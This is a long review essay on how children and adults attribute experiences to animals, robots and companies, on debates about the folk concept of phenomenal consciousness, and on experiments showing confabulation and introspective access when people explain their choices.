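People attribute experience to a being that cannot report it when they say that a newborn is conscious, that a dog is in pain or that a baby can see them. Psychologists and philosophers have surveyed thousands of people, some as young as three, about what animals, robots and companies can feel.

These surveys show fairly directly whether people attribute experiences, but less clearly whether people have the philosopher's concept of phenomenal consciousness. That concept groups pain, joy and seeing red together because each feels like something, and it excludes states such as the belief that the vet is expensive. A farmer who calls the vet to a lame cow has attributed pain to the cow, but she may never have thought of the cow's feeling pain and its seeing the grass as two examples of one thing. If nearly everyone has the concept,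 people might get it directly from their own experience, or they might all acquire the same theory. If hardly anyone has it without studying philosophy, having experiences is evidently not enough to supply it, and the concept claim becomes more plausible.

### Which things children credit with feelings

Before age two, children talk about people being happy or scared, and before age three they can work out some of what other people want and see. They take longer to decide which things other than people have such states.

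In *Preschoolers’ anthropomorphizing of robots*, Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois (2023) questioned 44 three-year-olds and 45 five-year-olds about an unfamiliar animal such as a tapir, a gadget such as an espresso maker, a humanoid robot called Nao, and Dash, a one-eyed robot that rolls around. They asked whether each could talk, had "feelings, like you do", could think and was alive. Five-year-olds said yes to an average of 2.9 of the four questions about the animal, which is about right for an animal that cannot talk. Their averages were 1.9 for Nao, 1.4 for Dash and 0.5 for the gadget. Three-year-olds said yes to about half the questions about each one.

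The three-year-olds' scores varied more than they would have if every child had guessed at random, so some children probably said yes to nearly everything and others said no. Their answers therefore don't show that three-year-olds think espresso makers have feelings. Still, about three-quarters of them said that the animal was alive. When they chose which pictured parts, such as a heart or gears, belonged inside each thing, they did slightly better than chance on animals and gadgets, but not on robots.

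Five-year-olds said the robot Nao had mechanical insides about four times in five, yet they said yes to about half the questions about whether it could think, feel and talk. Apparently, many of them did not think that mechanical insides rule out a mind. However, Goldman and colleagues combined the answers to these three questions into one score, and some robots can talk, so the score is only rough evidence of whether children thought Nao had feelings. *Between living and nonliving* (2019) similarly found that three-year-olds credited humanoid robots with both biological and psychological properties, whereas four- and five-year-olds credited them only with psychological ones.

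Children may also revise their views as they get to know real robots. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A child-robot theater afterschool program can promote children’s conceptualization of social robots’*, interviewed 21 children aged six to ten before and after a nine-week programme in which they danced, drew and acted with robots. The children thought the robots had limited emotional and social abilities, and after the programme they had a more realistic idea of what robots can sense and do. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of this they learned from the robots.

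Nearly all older children say that animals have feelings. Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17, and 190 adults, in 33 communities. They estimated that a child of nearly eleven has a 97% chance of saying that animals have feelings and an 88% chance of saying that they have thoughts. Four-year-olds' answers depended much more on where they lived, and their estimated chance of saying that animals have feelings ranged from 18% in a rural Congolese community to 99% in a rural Colombian one. In most communities, older children were more likely than younger ones to say that animals have thoughts, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

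Neldner and colleagues also asked children whether animals think and feel as humans do. Children aged nearly eleven had an estimated 65% chance of saying that animals feel as humans do, but a 9% chance of saying that animals think as humans do.

Adults also readily attribute experiences to animals. Amici, Gomez-Melara and colleagues (2025), in *Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries*, surveyed 741 adults in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and Spain. On a scale with a maximum of 1, participants rated monkeys an average of 0.90 for feeling pain, 0.84 for basic emotions such as fear, 0.76 for consciousness and 0.66 for emotions such as shame. The lower rating for consciousness than for pain is odd if "conscious" has its philosophical sense, in which anything that feels pain is conscious. Participants may have taken the word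 to mean something more demanding, such as self-awareness, and in Spanish and Portuguese the usual word for consciousness also means conscience.

### How people group mental capacities

If people have a general concept of experience, they should tend to attribute the various kinds of experience to a creature together or not at all. Someone who thinks a frog can feel pain should usually think it can also feel hunger and see green. Reuter explains in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that researchers look for such patterns because everyday language has no word for phenomenal consciousness that they could use to ask people directly.

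Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published the best-known study of this kind in 2007. As Reuter describes it, more than 1,200 people compared pairs of characters, including a frog, a fetus, a robot, God and a dead person. Each participant judged the pairs on one capacity, such as whether a frog or a fetus was more capable of feeling hunger. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation in the answers. The researchers called the first *experience*, which included hunger, pain, fear, joy and consciousness, and the second *agency*, which included self-control, planning, memory and thought. The division looks very similar to the one philosophers draw between states that feel like something and states that are about something.

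Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that the study showed how people compare characters, not how they group capacities. People thinking about joy ranked the characters much as other people did when thinking about pain, but it doesn't follow that anyone considers joy and pain related. Two people might both rank the Netherlands first among countries, one for its bicycles and the other for its cheese, without thinking the two are related.

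Weisman and colleagues therefore had each participant judge one or two characters on 40 capacities. In their first study, 200 American adults judged a beetle and 205 judged a robot. They chose these characters because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do. They repeated this study with 406 people, had another 200 judge both characters side by side, and had 431 people each judge one of 21 characters, from a human adult to a stapler. They then looked for capacities that people tended to grant or deny together.

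All four studies produced the same three groups, which Weisman and colleagues called body, heart and mind. The body group included hunger, pain, tiredness and fear. The heart group included embarrassment, pride, guilt and telling right from wrong. The mind group included remembering, recognising someone, making choices, hearing sounds and seeing things. So someone who thought a robot could see probably also thought it could remember, but might well deny that it could feel pain. "Being conscious" was in the body group, perhaps because people took it to mean being awake.

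Philosophers treat seeing and pain as two standard examples of phenomenal consciousness, yet these participants put them in different groups. Reuter argues that a third group need not trouble philosophers. Emotions might form a group of their own because an emotion such as pride both feels like something and is about something, such as one's garden. Philosophers have more difficulty explaining why participants separated seeing from pain.

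When Weisman and colleagues returned to having people compare characters, they easily reproduced the two dimensions found in 2007, even with all 40 capacities. The grouping that appears therefore depends on the task. A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow* says more generally that people have no single fixed view of the mind, because how they perceive it depends on the perspective they take.

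By the age of seven, American children group mental capacities much as adults do, into body, heart and mind. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2018), in *Folk philosophy of mind*, asked 247 children aged four to nine about 20 capacities of an animal, toy, robot or computer, with "no", "kinda" and "yes" as possible answers. Those aged seven to nine separated all three groups. Those aged four to six separated mind from the rest, but they did not clearly distinguish feelings such as hunger from emotions such as sadness. They may have grouped feelings more by whether they were pleasant, since one of their groups included hunger, anger and hurt feelings, and another included happiness, love and pride.

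The younger children also attributed more bodily capacities than mental ones to the characters, while the older children did the reverse. Weisman and colleagues suggest that younger children may think that a mind requires a living body, and that older ones are more open to the idea that machines can have minds. This is hard to reconcile with the four- and five-year-olds who gave robots psychological properties but no biological ones, though those robots looked human.

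Children also use these distinctions when they judge robots. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, described identical-looking robots to 287 children aged six to nine: one could understand things with its mind, one could feel things in its heart, one could feel things in its body, and one could do none of these. In the first study, children rated the robot with a heart as the nicest, and from the age of eight they were keener to learn from the robot with a mind than from the one with a body. The experimenters told the children what each robot could do, so the results do not show that children would have attributed feelings to any of the robots unprompted.

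Most of these studies took place in the United States, but in 2021 Weisman and colleagues published a comparison of five countries. They asked 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu about humans, animals and other things, with questions such as whether beetles get hungry or feel love. In every country, both adults and children separated cognitive abilities from bodily sensations. Neldner and colleagues report that emotions formed a third group in China, Thailand and the United States, but were divided between body and mind in Ghana and Vanuatu.

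Drawing on fieldwork, the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann (2021) similarly writes in *Mind* that every ethnography describes people who think, feel and are aware, but that societies understand mental life differently and draw the boundary between mind and world in different places. It would be surprising for people in Ghana and Vanuatu not to treat emotions as a separate kind of thing if this were obvious to anyone who had them. This supports a modest version of the concept claim, that culture helps shape how people classify their experiences, but it doesn't show that they needed a theory to notice fear or pain.

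### Companies that regret and robots that see red

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested in another way whether ordinary people distinguish experiences from other mental states. They asked about companies, which make plans but have no bodies. According to Reuter, people in their 2008 study rated how natural various sentences sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. "Acme Corporation intends to release a new product this January" averaged 6.3, but a sentence saying that the company was experiencing great joy averaged 3.7. Saying that Acme regretted its recent decision sounded natural (6.1), but saying that it felt regret did not (2.8). Knobe and Prinz concluded that people credit companies with intentions but not experiences, and so must distinguish between the two.

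However, the pairs of sentences also differed in whether the feeling was about something in particular. The company regretted a decision in one sentence and simply felt regret in the other. Adam Arico separated these differences in 2010 by using sentences such as "McDonald's is feeling upset about the court's ruling". He found that adding the word "feeling" made no difference to how natural a sentence sounded, but that specifying what the company was upset about made a substantial difference. People also may not have been thinking of the company as a single mind. In a later study by Arico and two colleagues, participants tended to replace the company's name with "they", as though the mental states belonged to its employees, and did so as much for intentions as for feelings.

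Justin Sytsma and Édouard Machery chose a robot instead. Their 2010 paper is the strongest challenge so far to the idea that ordinary people have the philosopher's concept. They noticed that Gray's group and Knobe and Prinz had not asked about seeing colours. They reasoned that anyone with the philosopher's concept should deny that a simple robot sees red or feels pain, since both are experiences.

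Sytsma and Machery described a robot called Jimmy that could tell colours apart, or that avoided something painful. Reuter reports that people without philosophical training tended to say that Jimmy saw red (5.15 on a scale from 1 to 7) but not that he felt pain (2.54). People with philosophical training mostly denied that he saw red (3.48). Sytsma and Machery suggested that studying philosophy may change people's intuitions about consciousness, though people who already think this way may be more likely to study philosophy.

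Several critics, including David Chalmers, replied that "see" can mean either detecting something or having a visual experience of it. Someone might say that a supermarket door sees a customer coming, meaning only that it detects her. If participants meant only that Jimmy could detect red things, they could have agreed with the philosophers about his experience. To test this, Sytsma and Ozdemir asked in 2019 whether Jimmy *experienced* red, and the average answer was not significantly different from the answer about seeing.

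This reply is weaker than it looks, because the new question may have been as ambiguous as the old one. Reuter also cites a study of everyday English in which Sytsma and Fischer found that ordinary people do not use "experience" in the philosopher's sense. For example, people say that someone experiences delays on the railway, and they could probably say the same of a timetable.

Even so, a difference needs explaining, because people could have taken "feel pain" to mean only detecting damage, and they evidently didn't. Sytsma and Machery first proposed that ordinary people care whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. In another experiment, people were less willing to say that a robot could smell bananas or vomit than that it could smell something with no particular odor. But Sytsma gave up this explanation in 2012, after further experiments.

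Another possibility is that people think of red as belonging to the tomato. On that view, a robot that reliably picks out red things would have all it needs to see red, but it would have no flesh in which to feel pain. Surveys give this idea mixed support. When Jonathan Cohen and Shaun Nichols described an alien who called a ripe tomato green and a human who called it red, only about half of participants said that one of them must be wrong. In a later study by critics of their method, 72% of participants treated colour as a real property of objects.

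### Pain that nobody feels

Most philosophers and pain scientists hold that pain simply is a feeling. On this view, people cannot have pain without feeling it, or be mistaken about having it when they do feel it. Philosophers often present this as common sense and use it to contrast experiences with physical objects such as chocolate bars, which can look different from how they are.

Many people accept that a pain can be unfelt or hallucinated. Reuter and Sytsma described badly injured soldiers who say they feel no pain until the fighting is over. They asked whether such a soldier has a pain during the battle that he doesn't feel, or has no pain. About 70% chose the pain he doesn't feel. In an earlier study with a third colleague, they described a woman who takes an antidepressant and later seems to feel a pain in her ankle. When they asked whether she might merely be hallucinating the pain,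 65% said she might.

Reuter and Sytsma conclude that most people think of pain as something in a part of the body, which the mind can miss or imagine. This fits Reuter's finding that people tend to say they *feel* a mild pain but *have* a severe one, much as they might say that a distant coat *looks* blue but a nearby one *is* blue. Researchers who compared English and Korean speakers found no major differences.

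But the soldier question gave people only two options, and someone who chose the unfelt pain may have been thinking mainly of the wound. Other researchers have found that answers depend heavily on context and proposed that "pain" has more than one meaning. A person might count a sleeping patient's bad back as a pain when talking to a doctor, but count only the feeling when deciding whether the patient is suffering. If so, people do have a concept of pain as a feeling, but philosophers were wrong to assume it is the only one.

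### Whether experience seems hard to explain

Many philosophers think that even a complete account of the brain would leave experience unexplained. If ordinary people shared this impression, it might come from introspection. Rodrigo Díaz tested this in 2021 by asking people, among other things, whether neural activity in a particular part of the brain fully explains the properties of pain. According to Reuter, 81% of participants thought that neural activity fully explains feelings of pain. This suggests that we mostly need to explain why philosophers, rather than people in general, find consciousness hard to explain. But people may agree with an official-sounding statement about the brain without considering what a full explanation would involve.

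Questions about duplicates give a different impression. Sytsma and Snater asked people to imagine an exact physical copy of their own body, including the brain. The average rating for whether the copy would feel pain when injured was only 4.25 out of 7, although anyone who thinks that the brain fully explains pain should be confident that it would. Some participants may simply have doubted that the copying machine would work, and the study did not check this by asking about physical features. Forstmann and Burgmer described a perfectly copied hamster and did ask about physical features, such as a scar. Even people who thought that the copy would keep these features rated its mental states about a point lower than the original's on a seven-point scale, though still above the midpoint. Forstmann and Burgmer analysed ratings of knowledge and feelings together, so it isn't clear whether these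 people doubted that the copy would have the original's knowledge, its feelings or both.

Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, separated the two in experiments about a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees a red rose, she seems to gain something new. Chalmers argues that if physical facts fully explained experience, seeing the rose would teach her nothing, so experience must be something beyond the physical.

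Berent suspected that people react to Mary's story as they do because her first sight of red seems to them like a bodily change. She thinks people are intuitive dualists, who regard minds as less physical than bodies, but who regard some mental states as more bodily than others. Seeing involves the eyes, while knowledge doesn't seem tied to any organ. People also tend to believe that a living thing has an essence located in its body, and that a change is profound if it reaches this essence, so a bodily change would seem to transform Mary. If people instead reacted to the story because they sensed that experience is not physical, they should judge the sight of red to be less bodily than her earlier knowledge.

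In five experiments, Berent asked participants how transformative various changes were. In the first four, she also asked how likely the changes were to show up in a brain scan, her main measure of whether something seemed bodily.

| Experiment | People analysed | What they compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Mary seeing red, and a billiards champion learning the physics of moving balls | Seeing red was more transformative, and likelier to show up in the brain than Mary's earlier knowledge |
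| 2 | 57 | Mary seeing red, and a painter of roses learning the science of colour | Seeing red was more transformative and likelier to show up in the brain |
| 3 | 29 | Mary seeing a rose consciously, and a rose flashed too briefly for her to notice | The conscious sight was more transformative and likelier to show up in the brain |
| 4 | 56 | The same as in experiment 3, with questions about the afterlife and a copied body | The same result, and people thought knowledge likelier than other mental traits to survive death but less likely to appear in the copy |
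| 5 | 28 | Mary and the billiards champion, and two AI systems with matching experiences | Only Mary's sight of red was transformative |

People who thought Mary's conscious sight of red was more transformative also tended to think it was more likely to show up in her brain. The correlation was significant in experiments 2, 3 and 4 (between 0.48 and 0.63) and just short of significant in experiment 1.

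Berent thinks these results count against treating the reaction to Mary's story as an insight into the nature of experience. If people found the sight of red so striking because they had noticed that it was non-physical, they should not have judged it especially likely to show up in the brain. A general insight into consciousness should also have made conscious knowledge seem transformative to them, but it did not. She claims that people's intuitions about experience have a psychological source and are therefore weaker evidence about what it is, but she does not claim to have shown that experience is physical.

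A reviewer objected that seeing colour for the first time is simply a bigger and more emotional change than taking a physics course. Berent replied that nobody had explained why a bigger change should seem more bodily, and that experiments 3 and 4 involved no comparison with knowledge. This reply only partly answers the objection, because consciously seeing one's first red rose is also a bigger event than failing to notice one.

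A more basic difficulty with the brain-scan question is that philosophers who think experience is not physical can still expect it to depend closely on the brain. They would expect a brain scan to detect Mary's first sight of red, just as their opponents would. Berent has some evidence that the question measured more than a belief in this dependence, because people who expected Mary's experience to show up in the scan also tended to expect sensations and similar traits in a copied body. Their answers about the scan were also correlated with their answers about the afterlife, which Berent attributes to a tendency to say yes, but the link with the copied body remained when she allowed for this tendency.

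A transformative experience also need not seem hard to explain. A first parachute jump may change someone's life without making her doubt that physics can explain everything that happened during it. Berent acknowledges that Chalmers never said people find Mary's experience transformative because it seems non-physical, and that her own argument depends on attributing something like this to his account. She also acknowledges that her experiments do not show that intuitive dualism causes the reaction.

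Berent's results are better evidence of what ordinary people believe. Philosophers usually think feelings are the part of the mind that resists physical explanation, and that knowledge and belief are comparatively easy to explain. The people in Berent's experiments saw knowledge as less bodily than feelings. So even if most people are dualists of a sort, they did not reach the philosophers' view of experience just by having experiences.

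### Whether the surveys measure only words

Questionnaires record how people respond to words, and people who share a concept may use different words for it. The American adults in the 2017 study grouped "holding beliefs" with guilt and pride, not with remembering. Weisman and colleagues suspect that they were thinking of moral convictions. The same adults grouped "having free will" with hunger, perhaps because they took it to mean being able to move about unprompted. Researchers could also misinterpret answers to questions that use "see", "feel" or "conscious".

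The word "conscious" is an especially poor guide to how children understand experience, because they rarely use it and may have the concept without the word. Reuter searched a large database of conversations with children and found that a child had used "conscious" or a similar term only once. The child was nine and was reading a story about a sick rabbit. Children had used "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times.

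Researchers do not have to rely on any one word, because they look at patterns across dozens of capacities. A quirk in the meaning of "see" would not by itself explain why people also grouped hearing sounds and judging depth with memory. Nor would a quirk of English explain why people in five countries separated thinking from bodily sensation. Neldner and colleagues avoided imposing ready-made categories by using open-ended interviews, which local collaborators translated using words that children would know.

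This reply works well for the claim that people attribute experiences. People almost everywhere say that animals have feelings, and they act on that belief, as when a farmer pays for a vet. The reply works less well for the claim that ordinary people lack the philosopher's concept, because "see", "hear" and "detect" could all refer to picking up information. If they do, the survey questions were not about the experience of seeing.

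Reuter cites three later surveys that included dreaming or vividly imagining something, states in which there is nothing outside to detect. People grouped these states more closely with feelings such as pain than they had grouped seeing. He suggests that people may regard seeing a colour as an experience when they think about a colourful dream, but not when they think about a colourful object. If he is right, people without philosophical training can form something like the philosopher's concept, but seldom need it. His suggestion would also explain why they disagree with philosophers about Jimmy, since people who are asked whether a robot sees a red thing are led to think about the thing.

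## Adults' explanations of their own choices

Surveys about which mental states people attribute to a frog or a robot don't show how people find out about their own. To study this in adults, psychologists have secretly influenced people's choices and then asked them to explain those choices. A confident but wrong explanation is called a confabulation, and it may come from inference.

### The stockings and the job applicant

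In the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the interviewer asked.

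Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people are aware of the products of their thinking but have little or no direct access to the processes behind them. For example, a person can recall her mother's maiden name but can't say how she did it. People seldom admit that they don't know what led to their choices. According to Nisbett and Wilson, they judge what would plausibly have caused the choice, using theories largely shared within their culture. They would accept a stocking's weave as a plausible reason for liking it, for instance, but not its position on a table.

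Nisbett and Wilson thought people's true explanations come from the same theories as their false ones. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may well be right. But Nisbett and Wilson suspected he had merely asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that no one he strongly disliked had been at this one.

If so, an observer with the same theories should be able to explain someone's judgements as well as that person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had never seen the file guessed how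 facts like these would influence such ratings.

The readers were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence: their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects of the facts. For the other three ratings, the correlations ranged from -0.31 to 0.14, so the readers had essentially no idea what had influenced them. The observers were about as accurate as the readers on every rating, and their guesses closely matched the readers' reports (correlations of 0.77 to 0.99). Nisbett and Wilson argued that the readers were more accurate about intelligence because the culture has much clearer rules about what counts as a sign of intelligence than about what makes someone likeable.

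However, these correlations compare averages. If the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, both could have reported its effect on them correctly even though the average effect was zero. Each reader also judged only one applicant, so nobody could work out what had influenced any particular reader. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

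*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes, and introspection with reasoning or looking back. A shopper might know that she felt each pair in turn and settled on the last, but she would need to compare many shoppers' choices to discover that the last pair had an advantage. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it means accepting that people's explanations of their choices often go beyond what they introspected.

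### Choice blindness

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but said that no experimental programme was continuing its work. They hoped to continue it with a method they had invented, which can show that an individual is giving reasons for a choice she did not make.

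In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice while looking at it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

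Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 46 of 354 occasions (13%). The total was no more than 26% even when Johansson and colleagues added every case in which someone later claimed to have noticed. People were no better at detecting swaps between faces that looked less alike. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had switched the photographs.

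Some explanations fitted only the face the participant had not chosen. For example, a participant might choose a blonde woman, receive a photograph of a dark-haired one, and give the dark hair as the reason for the choice. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone who had been handed a solemn face said she chose it because the woman was smiling. Many, such as "she has a nice face", fitted either. Independent raters found that people explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones.

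Clinicians had already seen confabulation in patients after surgery to cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, but these participants were healthy. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that people confabulate even when they explain choices they really made. Their results do not establish this, because a genuine explanation can sound just like a confabulated one. Some explanations fitted only the original face, which suggests that some people did remember their reasons.

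The effect also appears outside the original card trick. Before the main experiment, the same researchers had run three versions on a computer. Participants detected 19% of the swaps when choosing between abstract patterns, 32% with women's faces and 37% with men's faces. In the last version, eye tracking confirmed that they had looked at the faces both before and after choosing. The researchers later let people taste or smell two versions of a product and secretly switched the contents of the containers. People noticed at most a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, applied the method to pensions and investment. They report that in earlier experiments many people missed the change even when researchers had allowed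 for attention, interest in the task and social pressure.

Johansson and colleagues considered the possibility that participants forgot which face they had chosen, or that the new photograph may have overwritten their memory of the old one. Barreau and Morton give a similar explanation for why a three-year-old says she always thought there were pencils in the Smarties tube. An adult who no longer remembers which face she chose and finds a photograph in her hand has excellent evidence that she chose it, and any reason she gives for choosing it will be a reconstruction.

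Participants may also have come to like the face they received. Johansson and colleagues found in other work that a swap can change which option people later prefer. If that happened here, "I like her dark hair" could be true by the time someone says it, even though it wasn't why they made their choice. So choice blindness is strong evidence that people can misreport past choices and the reasons for them, but weaker evidence that they misreport what they like now.

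### Carruthers's account

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people know the causes of their behaviour, but accepted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans at least better than an observer does. The philosopher Peter Carruthers denies that people have direct access even to these. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), he argues that people learn of their own propositional attitudes only by interpreting themselves. He developed the argument in a book, *The Opacity of Mind* (2011).

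1. A person sees, hears and feels things. She also has mental images and talks to herself silently, and these resemble seeing and hearing.
2. All of this is available to her mindreading system, the part of the mind that applies a theory of mind to other people. Her beliefs, desires and decisions are not.
3. The system interprets what it receives, as it would interpret another person's words and behaviour. If she hears herself silently say "milk" as she passes a shop, it may conclude that she wants to buy some.
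4. The system does this quickly and unconsciously, so she seems just to know what she wants.

Carruthers improves on Gopnik's Cartesian buzz by specifying the evidence people use to identify their own thoughts. Someone who wants to go to Paris might picture the Eiffel Tower or silently say "Paris in the spring". Such evidence is also private, so he can explain how someone sitting still knows what she is thinking about.

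Carruthers argues that evidence from child development can't settle whether his account is right. One reason to agree is that the account fits most possible results. For example, children who understand their own minds before other people's may just have more evidence about themselves.

He relies more on the many cases in which people confabulate about their attitudes. If people interpret themselves, misleading evidence should produce sincere mistakes, as a photograph of the wrong face does. Nisbett and Wilson describe another example, a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman on high-school students' opinions about busing children between districts to integrate schools. After a discussion with a well-prepared opponent, most students who had supported busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned them that they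 would check the answers. On average, the former supporters recalled having opposed busing all along.

These teenagers made much the same mistake as a three-year-old with a Smarties tube, although they must have understood for years that beliefs can be false. But they were wrong about an opinion they no longer held. Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism copies only current beliefs, and Nichols and Stich always accepted that people use a theory of mind to explain their choices. So neither this experiment nor choice blindness shows whether their account or Carruthers's is right. To refute the monitoring account, researchers would have to show that people are often wrong about attitudes they currently hold, and identify those attitudes without relying on what people say about them.

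Carruthers also has to explain why people so rarely misunderstand their own inner speech. If a colleague mutters "I'll kill him", a listener has to work out whether it is a threat, a joke or a line from a play, but the colleague herself is seldom in doubt. Carruthers could reply that she has more context, including other words and images that came just before. This reply is harder to apply to unsymbolized thinking, in which people report a definite thought without any words or images. He does not accept such reports as evidence that people introspect their attitudes. On his account, people must be working out these thoughts from other clues or have overlooked an image.

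Carruthers accepts the process claim about attitudes but rejects it about sensations. He holds that people can introspect perceptions, mental images and inner speech, because these are what the mindreading system interprets. A person may need to interpret herself to learn that she is dreading the dentist, but not to become aware of her toothache. His account is therefore hard to use in support of the conclusion that experience is only a posit. Interpretation has to start from some evidence, and on his account that evidence consists of the states that philosophers usually give as examples of conscious experience.

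### When people explain their choices correctly

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people know more about their choices than Nisbett and Wilson thought. It reports five studies with samples that matched the US population in age, race and sex. In three, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality. To give people a reason to care, the researchers made those choosing films watch the trailer for one they had picked.

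Because each person made so many choices, the researchers could work out how that person had made them. They began with a standard model of choice, in which a person gives each attribute a weight *w* for its importance and each option a score *x* on that attribute, then adds up the results:

value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Suppose someone choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else zero. She will prefer a large home with a terrible kitchen (0.75 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.75) to a tiny one with a perfect kitchen (0.20). Many people simplify this calculation. They may consider only one attribute, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% used the full calculation, though earlier researchers had assumed that everyone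 did.

After choosing, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers compared these reports with the model that best fitted each person's choices.

| Choices | People analysed | Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | Identified their whole method correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 35% |
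| Homes, different pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 36% |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 47% |

Guessing would have identified the right method about 17% of the time. The correlations for homes are high partly because around half of those participants had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Senior faculty had the lowest average prediction, at 0.32.

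Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. To test this in the other two studies, Morris and colleagues showed each of 421 observers all the choices that one participant had made, and paid the observers according to how accurately they described that participant's method. The observers did fairly well, but the participants did better, which meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness of how they had chosen. The participants' average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were 24–35% more likely to identify the whole method.

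Participants might have known how they made their choices without introspecting. A New Yorker might remember giving up space for a good location, or have a theory about what sort of person she is. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled the chooser in traits such as age and race were no more accurate than other observers, though they should have shared more of the chooser's theories. Morris and colleagues think these explanations are unlikely but do not claim to have ruled them out. They suggest changing how people choose in a way nobody could predict, perhaps with subtle visual cues, and testing whether people can report the change.

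Carruthers has another explanation, which is that choosers interpret their own inner speech and imagery. Someone who silently says "too much traffic" forty times in 100 choices has good evidence that she cares about traffic, and an observer never hears it. The observers' lower scores are therefore strong evidence against the view that people have only public behaviour and shared theories to go on, but not against Carruthers's view. To test his explanation, researchers could have participants repeat a nonsense word aloud while choosing, which makes it hard to talk to oneself. If the choosers then did no better than observers, his explanation would look much more plausible.

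These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. The table listed every attribute by name, and attributes such as the kitchen are sensible things to care about. The researchers did not ask whether people also knew about influences that nobody would think of, such as the order of the rows. Someone could know exactly how much she cared about traffic and not know that she favoured whatever was on the right. Morris and colleagues caution that people may be less aware of what influences them in ordinary life, where options are rarely laid out in a table.

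### Lapses of attention

Some people in these studies described their choices perfectly, while others did worse than chance. Those who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than the rest. It would be odd for some people to report their decision processes so well if those processes were simply inaccessible to everyone.

In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) proposes that people often miss their own mental processes because they are attending to something else. The title refers to an experiment in which many people counting basketball passes in a film failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. They could have seen the gorilla if they had looked for it. Morris argues that we may similarly be able to become conscious of much of our thinking if we attend to it, and that training might help.

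Nisbett and Wilson conceded that their experiments could not show that people are never accurate. To show that, they would have had to interrupt people in the middle of a decision, tell them to watch their own thinking, or coach them in introspection. Johansson and colleagues likewise had no doubt that most people would spot the swapped photographs if they knew to look for them. But attending to a photograph is a different skill from attending to one's own reasons.

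Morris describes the existing evidence for his proposal as indirect, and says that therapists and mindfulness teachers largely take the proposal for granted. The study of homes and films does not test it, because the researchers told all the participants beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing and had no comparison group without this instruction. Even when training works, it is hard to tell why. A patient who learns in therapy that she snaps at her husband when she is worried about money may have noticed the worry, or she may have adopted her therapist's theory. Researchers could test this by teaching observers the same theories. If the training helped people explain their own choices much more than it helped observers explain those choices, better theories could not be the whole reason.

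### Choices and sensations

The participants who praised the dark hair of a woman they had rejected were wrong about their choice, but they were right about her hair color and, as far as anyone knows, about how she looked to them. Nisbett and Wilson listed current sensations among the things a person knows about herself. People may make mistakes about their sensations too, but researchers need different experiments to find those mistakes, because a person can be completely wrong about why she likes a face without being wrong about what it is like to see it.

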